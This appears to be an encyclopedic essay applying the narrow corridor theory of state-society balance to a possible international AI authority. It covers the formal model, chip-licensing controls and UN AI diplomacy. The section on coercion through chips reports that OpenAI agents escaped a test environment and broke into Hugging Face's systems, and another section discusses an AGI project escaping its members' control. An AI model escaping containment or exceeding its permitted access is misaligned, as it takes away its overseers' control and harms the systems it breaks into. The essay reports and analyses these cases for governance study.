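# State-society balance theory and global AI governance without a world state

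## The narrow corridor theory and the question of a global AI authority

*The Narrow Corridor: States, Societies, and the Fate of Liberty* is a 2019 book by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James A. Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics with Simon Johnson for research on how institutions form and shape prosperity. Its thesis is that people are free only where a capable state faces a society strong enough to control it. People lack protection from one another if the state is too weak, and from the state if society is too weak. The corridor is the range of conditions in which state and society are matched evenly enough that both grow stronger and liberty can last. The book is about countries, but advanced AI raises the question of whether anything could similarly keep an international body with power over AI in check.

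### Liberty and the four Leviathans

In *The Narrow Corridor to Liberty*, a 2018 World Bank lecture that previewed their book, Acemoglu and Robinson defined liberty as freedom from violence, the threat of violence and dominance. They took the last term from the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom dominance means having to "live at the mercy of another", exposed to harm that the other can inflict at will. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave is unfree even if the master never harms him, because nothing stops the master from doing so. By this standard, a powerful body's good conduct is not enough for liberty, because somebody must also be able to stop the body if its conduct changes.

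Acemoglu and Robinson borrow the name Leviathan, which Thomas Hobbes gave to the state in 1651, and classify states by their relationship to society. An absent Leviathan is a state too weak to govern, or no state at all. Their example is the Tiv of Nigeria, who used accusations of witchcraft to bring down men with too much power. The Tiv feared that any political hierarchy would end with one group dominating the rest. Custom kept order instead, but custom can restrict people as tightly as a police force, a condition Acemoglu and Robinson call the cage of norms. A despotic Leviathan governs effectively and dominates its society. Their main example is China, whose form of rule they trace to the ancient statesman Shang Yang, who held that "when the people are weak, the state is strong".

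A paper Leviathan has a constitution, ministries and courts, but it can enforce little and answers to few. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) notes that paper and absent Leviathans are both weak, but a paper Leviathan at least exists in law. Songhori gives Colombia and Lebanon as likely cases. The line is blurry enough that Robinson, in an interview with Nick Spencer, gave both Lebanon and Yemen as examples of the absent type.

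A shackled Leviathan, such as the United States or Britain, can enforce its laws, and its society can hold it to account. For Acemoglu and Robinson, it differs from the despotic kind only in its shackles. In a passage from their book reproduced in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Best Books of 2019*, they write that repression and dominance are "as much in its DNA" as in the despotic Leviathan's.

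### Organised society and the Red Queen

Acemoglu and Robinson use "society" to mean everyone outside the ruling elite. They judge its strength by its members' ability to act together, since numbers or discontent are not enough. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2022), which puts the theory into equations, defines society's capacity as the ability to solve collective action problems and to set and reach common goals. A collective action problem arises when everyone would gain from a joint effort but each person would rather leave the work to others. Citing the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, the article notes that groups that overcome this problem tend to have ways to monitor their members, punish shirkers and settle disputes. Such groups may use their capacity to vote, protest, strike or fight.

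The Red Queen effect is the race between state and society. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run to stay in the same place. As a state takes on more, people organise to control it and also ask more of it, so the state has to become more capable to keep up. *The Narrow Corridor* warns that if society stops keeping up, "the Shackled Leviathan can turn quickly into a despotic one" (quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *What is Good Government, and Why Is It So Rare and Precious?*, 2020).

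Britain between 1758 and 1833 is an example of this race. The historian Charles Tilly found that popular protest in the mid-eighteenth century concerned local people and local grievances. By the 1830s it had become national, and clubs and associations with a declared purpose ran much of it. Tilly argued that the state had changed first, and Acemoglu and Robinson adopt his explanation. The state raised more revenue, spent more and employed more people, so the decisions worth contesting now came from London, and people built organisations large enough to contest them.

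The theory is compatible with strong government. When William Beveridge published his plan for a British welfare state in 1942, the economist Friedrich Hayek feared that so large a state would slowly destroy the habit of liberty. Acemoglu and Robinson replied in their lecture that Hayek had missed the right remedy. They argued that a state can safely do more if society's power over it grows too, as they think happened in Sweden from the 1930s. They also noted that Sweden redistributed income partly by influencing wages. Economists consider this less efficient than taxes and transfers, but it left the state with less to administer and made it easier to control. A less efficient policy may therefore be preferable if outsiders can monitor it more easily.

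It is hard to say how evenly matched state and society must be. Songhori had four AI language models score the power of each in twelve countries, decade by decade, and compared the results with Varieties of Democracy, an index compiled from expert judgements. The scores for society followed the index closely in China and France. Decade-to-decade changes in the scores for state power showed almost no correlation with the index in most countries, partly because its measure of territorial control barely changes in settled states. The corridor is a way to reason about power, but nobody can yet measure a country's position precisely.

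### Why a constitution is not enough

Acemoglu and Robinson use the Mesopotamian story of Gilgamesh to illustrate the wrong way to restrain a ruler. Gilgamesh, king of Uruk, built a rich and secure city but abused its people. When they complained, the god Anu created Enkidu, a double as strong as the king, so that each would balance the other. Acemoglu and Robinson object that nobody controls Enkidu. In the epic, he and Gilgamesh become friends. They conclude that citizens should restrain the ruler themselves.

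Acemoglu applied the same reasoning to constitutions in MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*. He said that liberty comes from people who mobilise and set limits on their rulers, not from "checks and balances or from clever institutional design". The book calls the US Constitution a "Faustian bargain", because the Federalists designed it to limit popular power as well as absolute power, and because its deference to the states left the federal government unable to protect slaves, and later Black citizens, from violence. It traces the Bill of Rights to a struggle between elites and the people. Later gains in rights followed the Civil War, the civil rights movement and the women's movement, and Acemoglu thinks that counter-movements could reverse them.

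Rules and institutions are still useful. Liberal Currents' *A Fraught and Narrow Corridor for Liberty* argues that constitutional features describe a shackled Leviathan but don't explain what keeps it shackled. It attributes that to norms, such as a readiness to protest against abuses, together with bodies such as legislatures through which people can press their case. A written limit gives people a shared standard to defend, but a ruler can ignore it if nobody does. Robinson told Spencer that an election in Congo or Sierra Leone will not create a shackled Leviathan by itself. A treaty would seem to need the same kind of backing, since it is also a written text.

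### An authority above states

The harms of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, can cross borders. A model trained in one country could help someone in a second make a pathogen that spreads through a third. A government that strictly regulates its own laboratories is still exposed to risks from laboratories elsewhere. These risks have led to calls for international action. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, has gathered more than 133,000 signatures for a statement against building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. Someone would have to check that every country complied with such a ban.

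Rodrik (2021), in *The Right Scope of Global Governance and Democracy Enhancement*, limits the classic case for international rules on cross-border effects to two situations: a global commons, which all countries share and any of them can spoil, and "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies, by which one country gains at the expense of others. Rodrik is writing about the world economy, so applying the test to AI is an inference. Biased hiring software mostly hurts the country that tolerates it, and national law can deal with it. A risk of worldwide catastrophe looks much more like damage to a commons, since the developer's country takes a large share of the gains while everybody shares the danger. This reasoning supports a global authority over a few dangerous activities, but gives little support for one that governs AI in general.

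Even that narrow authority might need alarming powers. To prevent a disaster that a single careless laboratory could cause, it would have to monitor laboratories and data centres everywhere and be able to stop dangerous work there. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay on AI and the concentration of power, predicts that a frightening AI incident would lead to emergency measures that centralise control and enable authoritarian rule. It cites Stalin, who inherited a state that revolutionaries had strengthened, believing it would later wither away. One precedent proves little, but the corridor theory gives a general reason for the same fear, which is that a state becomes dangerous when its power grows and nothing outside it grows stronger too.

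Other writers doubt that such a body will ever exist. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a tension between controlling advanced AI and respecting every country's sovereignty, questions whether a durable global regime is possible, and advises the United States to focus on governance at home. In the terms of the narrow corridor theory, the lack of a global regime would be an absent Leviathan. A paper Leviathan seems at least as likely, if governments sign a treaty and then withhold the money and access needed to make it work.

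An international AI authority would be a body that states create by treaty, with some power to set, check or enforce rules on advanced AI across borders. It would not be a world state, which is a single government with a monopoly of legitimate force over the whole planet. States would delegate powers to the authority, usually on conditions, and could take them back. Its members would keep their own armies, police and taxes, and the authority would depend on them to carry out its decisions. They could also leave the treaty or stop cooperating. The familiar precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but commands no troops.

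Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note presented as work in progress, describes how a project to build AGI could turn into a world government. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Whoever builds it first decides whose instructions it follows. If AI then improves itself very quickly, the project that owns it might pull so far ahead that it could automate almost the whole economy, raise its own army and prevent anyone else from catching up. Rival governments could try to prevent this by threatening war or cutting off the supply of chipmaking components. A joint project of many governments would be harder to stop, because it would start with more military force and could include the entire chip supply chain. Forethought still prefers a project run by several governments to one run by a single government, because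 the others could resist if one of them turned authoritarian.

The scenario depends on very fast and very concentrated progress, and Forethought admits that nobody knows how fast or concentrated it would be. But the scenario illustrates how an authority that builds frontier AI, unlike one that only inspects it, might one day no longer need its members' force and access. Delegation and exit would then no longer restrain it.

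### The corridor applied to AI inside nations

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the corridor directly to AI, one country at a time. They ask what happens to free societies once AI performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks, and argue that the balance between state and society could fail on either side.

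AI can lead to despotism through surveillance and administration. Governments can regulate only what they can observe, and AI makes observation easier. This lets them punish every minor offence, including those that officials used to overlook. Bullock and colleagues cite the 2022 recall of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty crossings. Once a machine did it, the regulator could see every instance. AI can also replace officials. Human administrators bring loyalties and moral judgement to their work, and it is unclear whether AI agents would. If a government runs on AI systems without deliberately providing for wider input, very few people end up making the decisions.

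The state could become absent if individuals and private groups adopt AI faster than governments do. They could use it to hide money and invent identities, manipulate elections or coordinate an insurgency, until the state could no longer govern. Bullock and colleagues propose technology that protects privacy, research that makes AI decisions easier to inspect, agencies in which humans oversee AI, and large-scale public deliberation with AI's help. They illustrate their argument with examples but do not try to measure how close any country is to leaving the corridor. Their remedies are also mostly safeguards that governments and developers would design. Public deliberation comes closest to the mobilised society on which Acemoglu and Robinson rely, but Bullock and colleagues say little about how people would organise against a government that did not want to listen.

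The paper by Bullock and colleagues barely addresses international governance. It treats geopolitical competition as a force that can disturb the balance inside a country, and it mentions "international norm-setting" once, as the largest scale at which to experiment with new forms of governance. It discusses no treaty body or global authority. Acemoglu and Robinson's lecture similarly treats the world beyond the state as a set of outside influences on national corridors. In their account, the human rights movement helps to check repression, while the system of sovereign states strengthens rulers and weakens civil society. No published work appears to extend the corridor to an international AI authority.

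Acemoglu's recent comments on AI are also national in scope. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same*, reports that Acemoglu wants AI that makes workers more effective, changes to the taxation of capital and wages, limits on the dominance of big technology companies and a stronger voice for workers. He doubts that liberal democracy could survive if half or more of the population lost their jobs and their sense of dignity. The corridor theory suggests one reason, which is that people without jobs cannot strike. Bullock and colleagues also cite research which holds that factory employment made mass mobilisation more likely and harder to suppress. AI might therefore weaken organised society in many countries while governments were building a global authority that society would need to restrain.

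### What is the Leviathan, and what is the society?

Applying the theory internationally requires specifying what would play the role of the state and what would play the role of society. Acemoglu and Robinson do not take this step, which relies on what international relations scholars call the domestic analogy, the contestable inference that what works between people inside a state will work between states.

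Acemoglu and Robinson define the state, their Leviathan, as a set of institutions together with the elites who control them. By that definition, if a few powerful governments paid for a global AI authority, staffed it and enforced its decisions, they would be part of the Leviathan along with the authority itself. An account that looked only at the inspectors and their headquarters would miss most of the power. AI companies are harder to place in a balance between state and society. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that a balance of power in the age of AI has four parties: the people, the state, enterprises, and some AI systems. The paper confines its proposals to liberal democracies with market economies, but the difficulty it raises is at least as great for a global body, since a company that trains frontier AI is neither the authority nor part of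 the non-elite public.

The other role is the counterweight, which would constrain the authority as society constrains a state. Member states could do this by withholding money and access or by leaving. But they are governments run by elites, so their restraint would resemble Enkidu's check on Gilgamesh more than control by the people of Uruk. Courts and review bodies could rule against the authority, but someone would have to act on their rulings. Campaigns, unions, professional networks and other cross-border groups best fit the theory's definition of society. They would have to organise across dozens of countries, some of which suppress such groups at home, against a body that most of their members would never deal with directly.

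## The formal model of state and society

In their 2022 article, Acemoglu and Robinson model the Red Queen effect as a contest between society and the elite that controls the state. Each side can invest in its capacity, and the side with more capacity is more likely to win the country's income. The equations show when both sides keep investing and when one of them stops.

### Capacity and the contest

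Society's capacity is x and the state's capacity is s, and both lie between 0 and 1. Society invests in its own capacity at a rate iₓ, and the elite invests in the state's at a rate iₛ. Both capacities depreciate at a rate δ because organisations decay if nobody maintains them. Society's capacity therefore changes at the rate iₓ − δ and the state's at the rate iₛ − δ, so each side has to invest at the rate δ to keep its capacity constant.

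Investment costs society cₓ(i) and the elite cₛ(i), and each extra unit costs at least as much as the one before. When a side's capacity is below a threshold, γₓ for society and γₛ for the state, each unit of investment costs an extra γₓ − x or γₛ − s. This extra cost represents the difficulty of getting started. Before a government can collect an excise tax, it has to train, pay and supervise officials all over the country, but a second tax is cheaper because the officials are already there. People who have never organised face a similar difficulty.

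The two sides compete for the income of the economy, which Acemoglu and Robinson at first fix at 1. The winner takes all of it. The elite wins if

s ≥ x + σ

where σ is a random term that stands for luck. H(z) is the probability that σ is no greater than z, so the elite wins with probability H(s − x). The density of σ, written h, measures how likely σ is to fall close to a given value. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that h is symmetric with a single peak at zero. Luck then favours neither side, and small upsets are more likely than large ones.

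In an earlier version of the article, *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (2017), Acemoglu and Robinson let the two sides avoid a fight by dividing the income according to their chances of winning, and the results are the same. The elite's chance of winning then works like a tax rate, since people would rather fight than pay more.

### The equations of motion

In the basic version, each player is soon replaced by a successor and ignores what happens afterwards. Society weighs its chance of winning against the cost of investing. A little more capacity raises that chance by h(x − s), the density at the current gap between the two sides. Society therefore invests up to the point where

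h(x − s) = cₓ′(iₓ) + max{γₓ − x, 0}

The term cₓ′ is society's marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of investment. The last term is the surcharge, which is zero once x reaches γₓ. The elite's condition has the same form, with s and x swapped. Because h is symmetric, extra capacity is worth the same to both sides, whichever is ahead.

Solving each condition for investment and subtracting depreciation gives the two equations of motion. A dot marks a rate of change over time, and (cₓ′)⁻¹ converts a benefit into the amount of investment it justifies:

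ẋ = max{(cₓ′)⁻¹(h(x − s) − max{γₓ − x, 0}), 0} − δ

ṡ = max{(cₛ′)⁻¹(h(s − x) − max{γₛ − s, 0}), 0} − δ

Each side invests as much as the closeness of the contest justifies after any surcharge, and its capacity depreciates by δ. The outer "max" keeps investment from being negative. The equations apply as long as neither capacity has reached 0 or 1.

The race between state and society comes from the peak in h. When the two sides are nearly even, a little more capacity could easily decide the contest, so both invest heavily. When one side is far ahead, a little more capacity would rarely change the result, so the weaker side stops investing, and the stronger side then has less reason to invest. Economists call this the discouragement effect, and Acemoglu and Robinson take it from work by Christopher Harris and John Vickers on races between competitors.

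### Three stable outcomes

Proposition 1 of the article identifies three stable outcomes, meaning that the two capacities return to them after a small disturbance:

- In the inclusive state, x and s both equal 1.
- In the despotic state, x is 0 and s lies between γₛ and 1.
- In the weak state, s is 0 and x lies between γₓ and 1.

Acemoglu and Robinson use Switzerland to illustrate the inclusive state, Prussia the despotic state and Montenegro the weak state. In the lecture slides *Political Economy of Weak States*, Acemoglu (2017) matched these types to the shackled, despotic and absent Leviathans, in that order. The model has no separate outcome for the paper Leviathan because it measures what a state can do and ignores its legal form.

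The proposition assumes that costs make investment worthwhile when the two sides are even and pointless when the gap between them is as wide as possible. It also assumes that the two sides' costs of maintaining capacity differ at least slightly. A side with no capacity must also face a higher cost to start building it than its rival faces to continue, which is why a defeated side does not recover.

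The inclusive state ends with the most capacity. In a despotic state, the elite faces no opposition and gains little from more capacity, so it stops building where h(s) = cₛ′(δ), the point at which the benefit of more capacity only just covers the cost of upkeep. In an inclusive state, society's strength keeps that benefit near its peak, so the elite and society both build until they reach the maximum. This contradicts an older view, associated with the political scientist Samuel Huntington, that states build capacity when a powerful group dominates everyone else.

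Songhori's language-model scores do not clearly confirm the prediction. State power scores about 8.5 out of 10 in India, which Songhori classes as shackled, and above 8 in Iran after the 1979 revolution, which counts as despotic. The difference is small, and there was little agreement among the four language models' scores on how India's state had changed from decade to decade.

More capacity is also not always better. When income is fixed at 1, state and society reach the inclusive state by investing heavily in a contest over income that does not grow, and Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that society as a whole gains nothing from this. Society does gain when they let income rise with both capacities, because a capable state provides public services and an organised society cooperates better. The model still produces the same three outcomes with this change.

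### A worked example

Suppose that h(z) = 1 − |z| for gaps between −1 and 1, that both thresholds are 0.3 and that depreciation is 0.1. Let the marginal cost of investment be 0.4 + i for the elite and 0.42 + i for society. This example meets all of Acemoglu and Robinson's conditions except smoothness, because h has a kink at zero. The kink does not affect the dynamics here because the equations of motion depend on the value of h, not its slope.

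| Start (x, s) | Benefit of extra capacity at the start | Society's investment at the start | Elite's investment at the start | End (x, s) | Elite's chance of winning at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.60 | (1, 1) | 50% |
| (0.1, 0.8) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0.5) | 87.5% |
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | (0.48, 0) | 13.5% |

From (0.5, 0.5), society's capacity grows at 0.58 − 0.1 = 0.48 and the state's at 0.60 − 0.1 = 0.50. The state reaches the maximum of 1 after slightly more than one unit of time, when society is at about 0.98. Society then reaches 1 as well, and both stay there.

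From (0.1, 0.8), the gap is 0.7 and extra capacity is worth only 0.3. The first unit of investment would cost the elite 0.4 and society 0.42 plus a surcharge of 0.2, so neither invests. Both capacities fall by 0.1 per unit of time, and after one unit of time society has none left while the state is down to 0.7. Once the state falls below 0.6, the benefit of investment again exceeds its cost, and the state settles at 0.5, where the benefit of more capacity, 0.5, equals the cost of upkeep, 0.4 + 0.1. Society cannot recover, because its first unit would be worth 0.5 and cost 0.42 + 0.3 = 0.72.

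Starting from (0.8, 0.1), the state instead disappears after one unit of time, and society declines to 0.48. This is slightly below the despotic state's 0.5 because society's power takes slightly more effort to maintain.

When both capacities are above 0.3, both grow as long as the gap between them is less than 0.48. The corridor in this example is therefore fairly wide, but its width depends on the marginal cost of investment. If that cost rose by 0.15 for both sides, they would grow together only when the gap was less than 0.33. Anything that makes organising easier lowers the cost and widens the corridor.

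### Why the same shock can help or harm

Proposition 2 concerns shocks to the starting point, such as a war or a new military technology that forces a state to build capacity quickly. Acemoglu and Robinson show that the effect depends on where the country was before the shock. Each stable outcome has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. A shock changes the long-run outcome only if it moves the country from one basin into another.

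In the worked example, where each pair gives the strength of society and then of the state, a sudden gain of 0.3 in state capacity can have opposite effects. In a country at (0.8, 0.1), the state would disappear without the gain. The gain moves the country to (0.8, 0.4), and both sides then grow until they reach (1, 1). A country at (0.4, 0.7) would reach (1, 1) without the gain. The gain moves it to (0.4, 1), where the gap of 0.6 is too wide for either side to invest. Society's strength then falls to zero, and the state's falls to 0.5, half of what it would have been without the gain. A smaller gain may not change the long-run outcome. At (0.8, 0.1), a gain of 0.1 leaves the state too far behind society, and it still disappears.

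The boundaries between the basins can also move. In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2017 version, if society's capacity becomes more useful to the economy, a country that was heading for the inclusive outcome can move into the basin of the weak state. Society then has more reason to invest and outgrows the state, which stops investing.

### Patient players

Players who look far enough ahead always reach the inclusive outcome (Proposition 3). Acemoglu and Robinson measure impatience by a discount rate ρ, so a player with a high ρ cares little about the future. When ρ is above an upper threshold, the three outcomes are the same as before. When it is below a lower threshold, only the inclusive outcome, x = s = 1, remains, and every starting point leads there. Between the two thresholds, the despotic or the weak outcome may disappear while the other survives.

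A defeated society could invest heavily for a limited time, paying the surcharge until x passed γₓ, and then keep building at the ordinary cost. A short-sighted society refuses because the expense comes first, but for a patient one the lasting gain far outweighs the temporary expense, so x = 0 cannot be a resting point. The same reasoning applies to an elite with no state.

Acemoglu and Robinson find impatience plausible, since ruling families die out, lose wars or lose their states to foreign rivals. But their 2017 simulation, with depreciation of 0.1, behaved like the basic model only when the discount rate ρ was above 60 per unit of time. At a rate of 30, the dynamics already looked very different. A player with a discount rate of 60 has an expected life of one-sixtieth of a unit of time, in which a neglected capacity would shrink by less than 0.002. In that example, at least, the basic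 model describes players who hardly look ahead.

### Starting from almost nothing

In the worked example, the state and society both start at zero and grow together. Extra capacity is worth 1 to each, which is enough to cover the surcharge, so society grows at 0.18 and the state at 0.2. Acemoglu and Robinson note, however, that few premodern societies followed the inclusive path, and that several moved directly from a despotic state to a weak one.

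Acemoglu and Robinson therefore add a variant, in the appendix to the 2022 article, in which the inclusive outcome is possible only once both capacities pass certain thresholds. The surcharge on investment now depends on relative strength. When both sides are below a common threshold γ, the weaker one pays extra for each unit of investment and the stronger one gets a discount of the same size. Any gap between them, z = x − s, then tends to widen, and near z = 0 it grows at a rate proportional to its size. They conclude that if both sides start with capacities near zero, one ends up dominant, and that a balanced race can begin only at higher levels of capacity.

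This conclusion also depends on costs. The simulation of the variant makes investment about three times as expensive as in the basic example. If investment were as cheap as in the basic example, and both sides faced the elite's costs, a society at 0.05 and a state at 0.1 would still climb together. By the time society passed 0.3, the state would be only about 0.16 ahead, close enough for the race to continue. Two weak parties therefore risk missing the inclusive path when capacity is expensive to build and is cheaper for the leader than for the follower.

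### Other models of the same balance

Mathematicians have modelled the corridor in other ways, with different results. Kavadar, Demirci and Isik (2026), in *Near-critical interior dynamics in a model of state–society interaction*, use equations that ecologists developed for competing species. State and society each slow the other's growth, but only cases in which both survive this interference are considered, so the model has a single long-run outcome, coexistence. As the interference approaches the limit for survival, the two sides take longer to reach that outcome and stay close together on the way. Kavadar and colleagues call this slow approach the corridor. Their equations imply that both sides would be strongest if they left each other alone, the reverse of the Red Queen effect.

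Salishev's *The Narrow Corridor of Stable Solutions in an Extended Osipov–Lanchester Model* (2025) starts from equations for armies that wear each other down. The ratio y of one side's strength to the other's changes according to ẏ = αy² − β. If α and β are both positive, each side damages the other, and one is gone within a finite time. A balance is stable only if α and β are both negative, so that each side's strength adds to the other's. The ratio then settles at √(β/α). In practice α and β would drift over time, and Salishev finds that the balance is secure only if something pushes them back before they become positive.

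The three models differ on how one side's growth affects the other. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that it spurs a close rival and discourages a distant one. Kavadar and colleagues assume that it always hinders the other side, and Salishev assumes that a lasting balance requires it to help. Mathematics alone cannot show which model is right for a particular pair of rivals.

### What the model assumes

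Acemoglu and Robinson treat the elite and society as single players, each with one aim and one level of capacity. In *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, the economist Avinash Dixit (2021) objected to the same simplification in their book, arguing that "state" and "society" should be broken down to examine the interactions within each as well as between them.

*Statehood Without Capacity* (2026) models a country whose elite is divided into two blocs, each of which decides in every period whether to support a unified government. Either bloc can prevent unification alone. Meanwhile, foreign recognition and money may keep the project of statehood alive while its institutions stay weak. The result resembles a paper Leviathan and arises without any pressure from society.

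In the model, state and society compete inside one country. Foreign powers are not players and matter only through shocks, such as the threat of war. A single contest decides who gets the only prize, the country's income. Even when that income grows with the capacities of state and society, the two cannot trade concessions across issues or agree that the state may act in some areas but not in others.

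Finally, neither player in the model can leave. Society cannot emigrate or join another state, and the elite cannot take its share of the income elsewhere. A losing side can only invest more or let its capacity decay, whereas a government losing influence over an international AI authority could also withdraw from the treaty.

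## Which powers would make an international AI body a Leviathan

The corridor theory is about bodies that can make others obey, so how much an international AI body needs a counterweight depends on what it could do to a government or company that refused to cooperate. It could do a great deal, even without soldiers, if it controlled the world's AI chips, but very little if it only published reports.

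### The parts of state capacity

Force is the ability to compel people physically, through police or an army. Revenue pays for everything a state does. Officials use information to learn what people own and do, and adjudication to decide who has broken a rule. A body can have one of these powers without the others. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, has information but no force.

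In *The Autonomous Power of the State* (1984), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without negotiating with society. Infrastructural power is the ability to carry out decisions across a territory. An emperor of China could in principle do as he liked with any subject, but he had too few officials to govern daily life in most villages. A modern democracy can deduct income tax from wages before workers receive them, but its leaders need a parliament's consent to set the rate. The despotic Leviathan of the corridor theory has both kinds of power.

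An AI authority would need infrastructural power over an unusually small set of sites, namely the factories that make advanced chips and the data centres that hold them in bulk. It would first need to know who owned large clusters of chips and what those owners were training, since it could enforce nothing without this information. It would also need staff who could understand this information. In Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026), Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, points to the gap in expertise between AI companies and the public bodies that are supposed to check them.

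Hiring such people costs money. Most international bodies depend on contributions from their members, but the World Intellectual Property Organization gets more than 90% of its income from fees, mainly on patent applications. An AI authority that charged for licences or chips could become similarly hard for its members to defund. Of a Leviathan's powers, it could most easily do without its own means of force, as long as governments used theirs on its behalf.

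### A ladder of powers

The table orders six possible powers roughly from weakest to strongest. This order is an inference from Mann's definition and Pettit's idea of dominance.

| Power | What the body does | What it could do to an unwilling state or company |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific advice | Assesses risks and publishes the results | Embarrass it |
| Common standards | Defines tests and safe practice | Give others a reason not to deal with it |
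| Inspection | Checks laboratories and data centres | Report a violation or a refusal |
| Licensing of training runs | Permits or forbids the training of large models | Declare its work illegal and ask governments to stop it |
| Control of compute | Allocates chips or disables them | Stop the work directly |
| Sole development | Builds the strongest systems and prevents others from doing so | Leave it permanently weaker |

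Advice can change which dangers governments worry about, but nobody has to follow it. Standards can have more force than they appear to. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has no founding treaty and no police. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, banks elsewhere treat business with those countries as risky, and governments change their laws to get off the lists. AI standards could work the same way if insurers, cloud providers and large customers insisted on them. A standards body could then dominate companies if they needed its certificate to do business and it could refuse the certificate as it pleased. A standard that controls access to a market can hurt more than an inspection, so the ladder is only approximate.

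Inspectors can discover that a government is cheating, but they cannot make it stop. IAEA inspectors left North Korea in December 2002 after its government ordered them out. Inspection can still harm the party that agrees to it. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Inspectors of frontier AI might see model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and anyone who copied those files would have the model.

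Licensing is the first power on the ladder that lets a body forbid something outright. It requires a rule about which training runs need permission, probably based on how much computation they use. The authority would have to revise that rule as developers learned to do more with less computation. If the authority could refuse a licence without giving reasons, a company whose home government enforced the licences would be at its mercy. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the danger.

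Any government with its own laboratories and chips could ignore an international body's AI licences. The International Seabed Authority, for example, licenses mineral exploration on the seabed beyond national waters. The United States never joined, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for the same seabed under American law.

If the body were the sole developer of AI, the governments that created it could also end up at its mercy, as in Forethought's scenario of a joint AGI project that no longer needs its members. If it had lesser powers, the members would keep something it depends on. Control of compute is the hardest case to judge because it is unclear how much the body would depend on its members.

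### Coercion through chips

An authority could control compute by refusing to supply new chips or by disabling chips that customers already have. A refusal works gradually. Suppose a state owns 10 per cent of the world's AI chips and the world's total doubles every year. If the authority cut off new supplies and the state could make none itself, the state's share would fall to 1.25 per cent after three years, even if none of its chips wore out. The state could keep using its existing systems but would drop out of the competition to build stronger ones.

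Disabling chips would work much faster. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, describes offline licensing, in which a secure component in the chip permits a limited amount of use and then requires a new licence. The licence carries a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the chip can check the signature without an internet connection. If no licence arrives, the chip stops working or slows down.

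Refusing to sell something is not always coercion. A state that has never had advanced chips misses a benefit if nobody will sell it any, but is no worse off than before. However, a state is exposed to serious harm if its hospitals, banks and ministries run on chips that somebody else can turn off. By Pettit's test, whoever can turn off the chips dominates that state, even if they renew every licence on time. The authority could also carry out a decision inside a country without sending anyone there, which is an extreme form of infrastructural power.

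Banking offers a partial precedent. SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks in March 2012 and several Russian banks in March 2022. It has no army, and the disconnections did real damage. But SWIFT acted because European Union law required it to. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that the power to cut others off from a network belongs mainly to the states with legal authority over its central points. The disconnections also did not make Russia end its war in Ukraine, so this kind of harm can be severe without producing obedience.

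An AI authority would also depend on states. Governments would have to make chipmakers install the lock, stop smugglers from selling chips without it, and protect the building where the authority kept its key. But the authority might not need their help each time it used the power. Once locked chips were in place, it could shut down a data centre by doing nothing, and a member that regretted the arrangement would have to replace its chips or break the lock. A system in which chips run until the authority orders them to stop would be less dangerous, since governments could try to block the order.

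The burden would fall unevenly. A government with chip designers and factories under its own law could order them to supply new software or chips, but a government that imported everything could not. The same authority might therefore be a paper Leviathan to the United States and a despotic one to most of the world.

Alternative suppliers weaken this power. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (Reuters, in Chronicle.lu, 2026) reports that Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. An authority that controlled only some of the world's chips or models would drive its targets to whoever controlled the rest.

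### International AI diplomacy in 2025 and 2026

No international body had the power to inspect, license or switch off frontier AI in late 2026. The UN's institutions were still limited to advice and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other groups. It did so by consensus, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

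The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that they serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two. The United States had asked for the vote, and its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's account of the meeting.

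Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue's opening session in Geneva in July 2026, where the panel presented its first report. The panel's chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought that doing so would politicise the evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). The Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs are to seek common understandings on priorities for international AI governance (Center on International Cooperation, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, 2026). Oweke told Stokel-Walker that governments could review and strengthen the two mandates only in 2027 or 2028.

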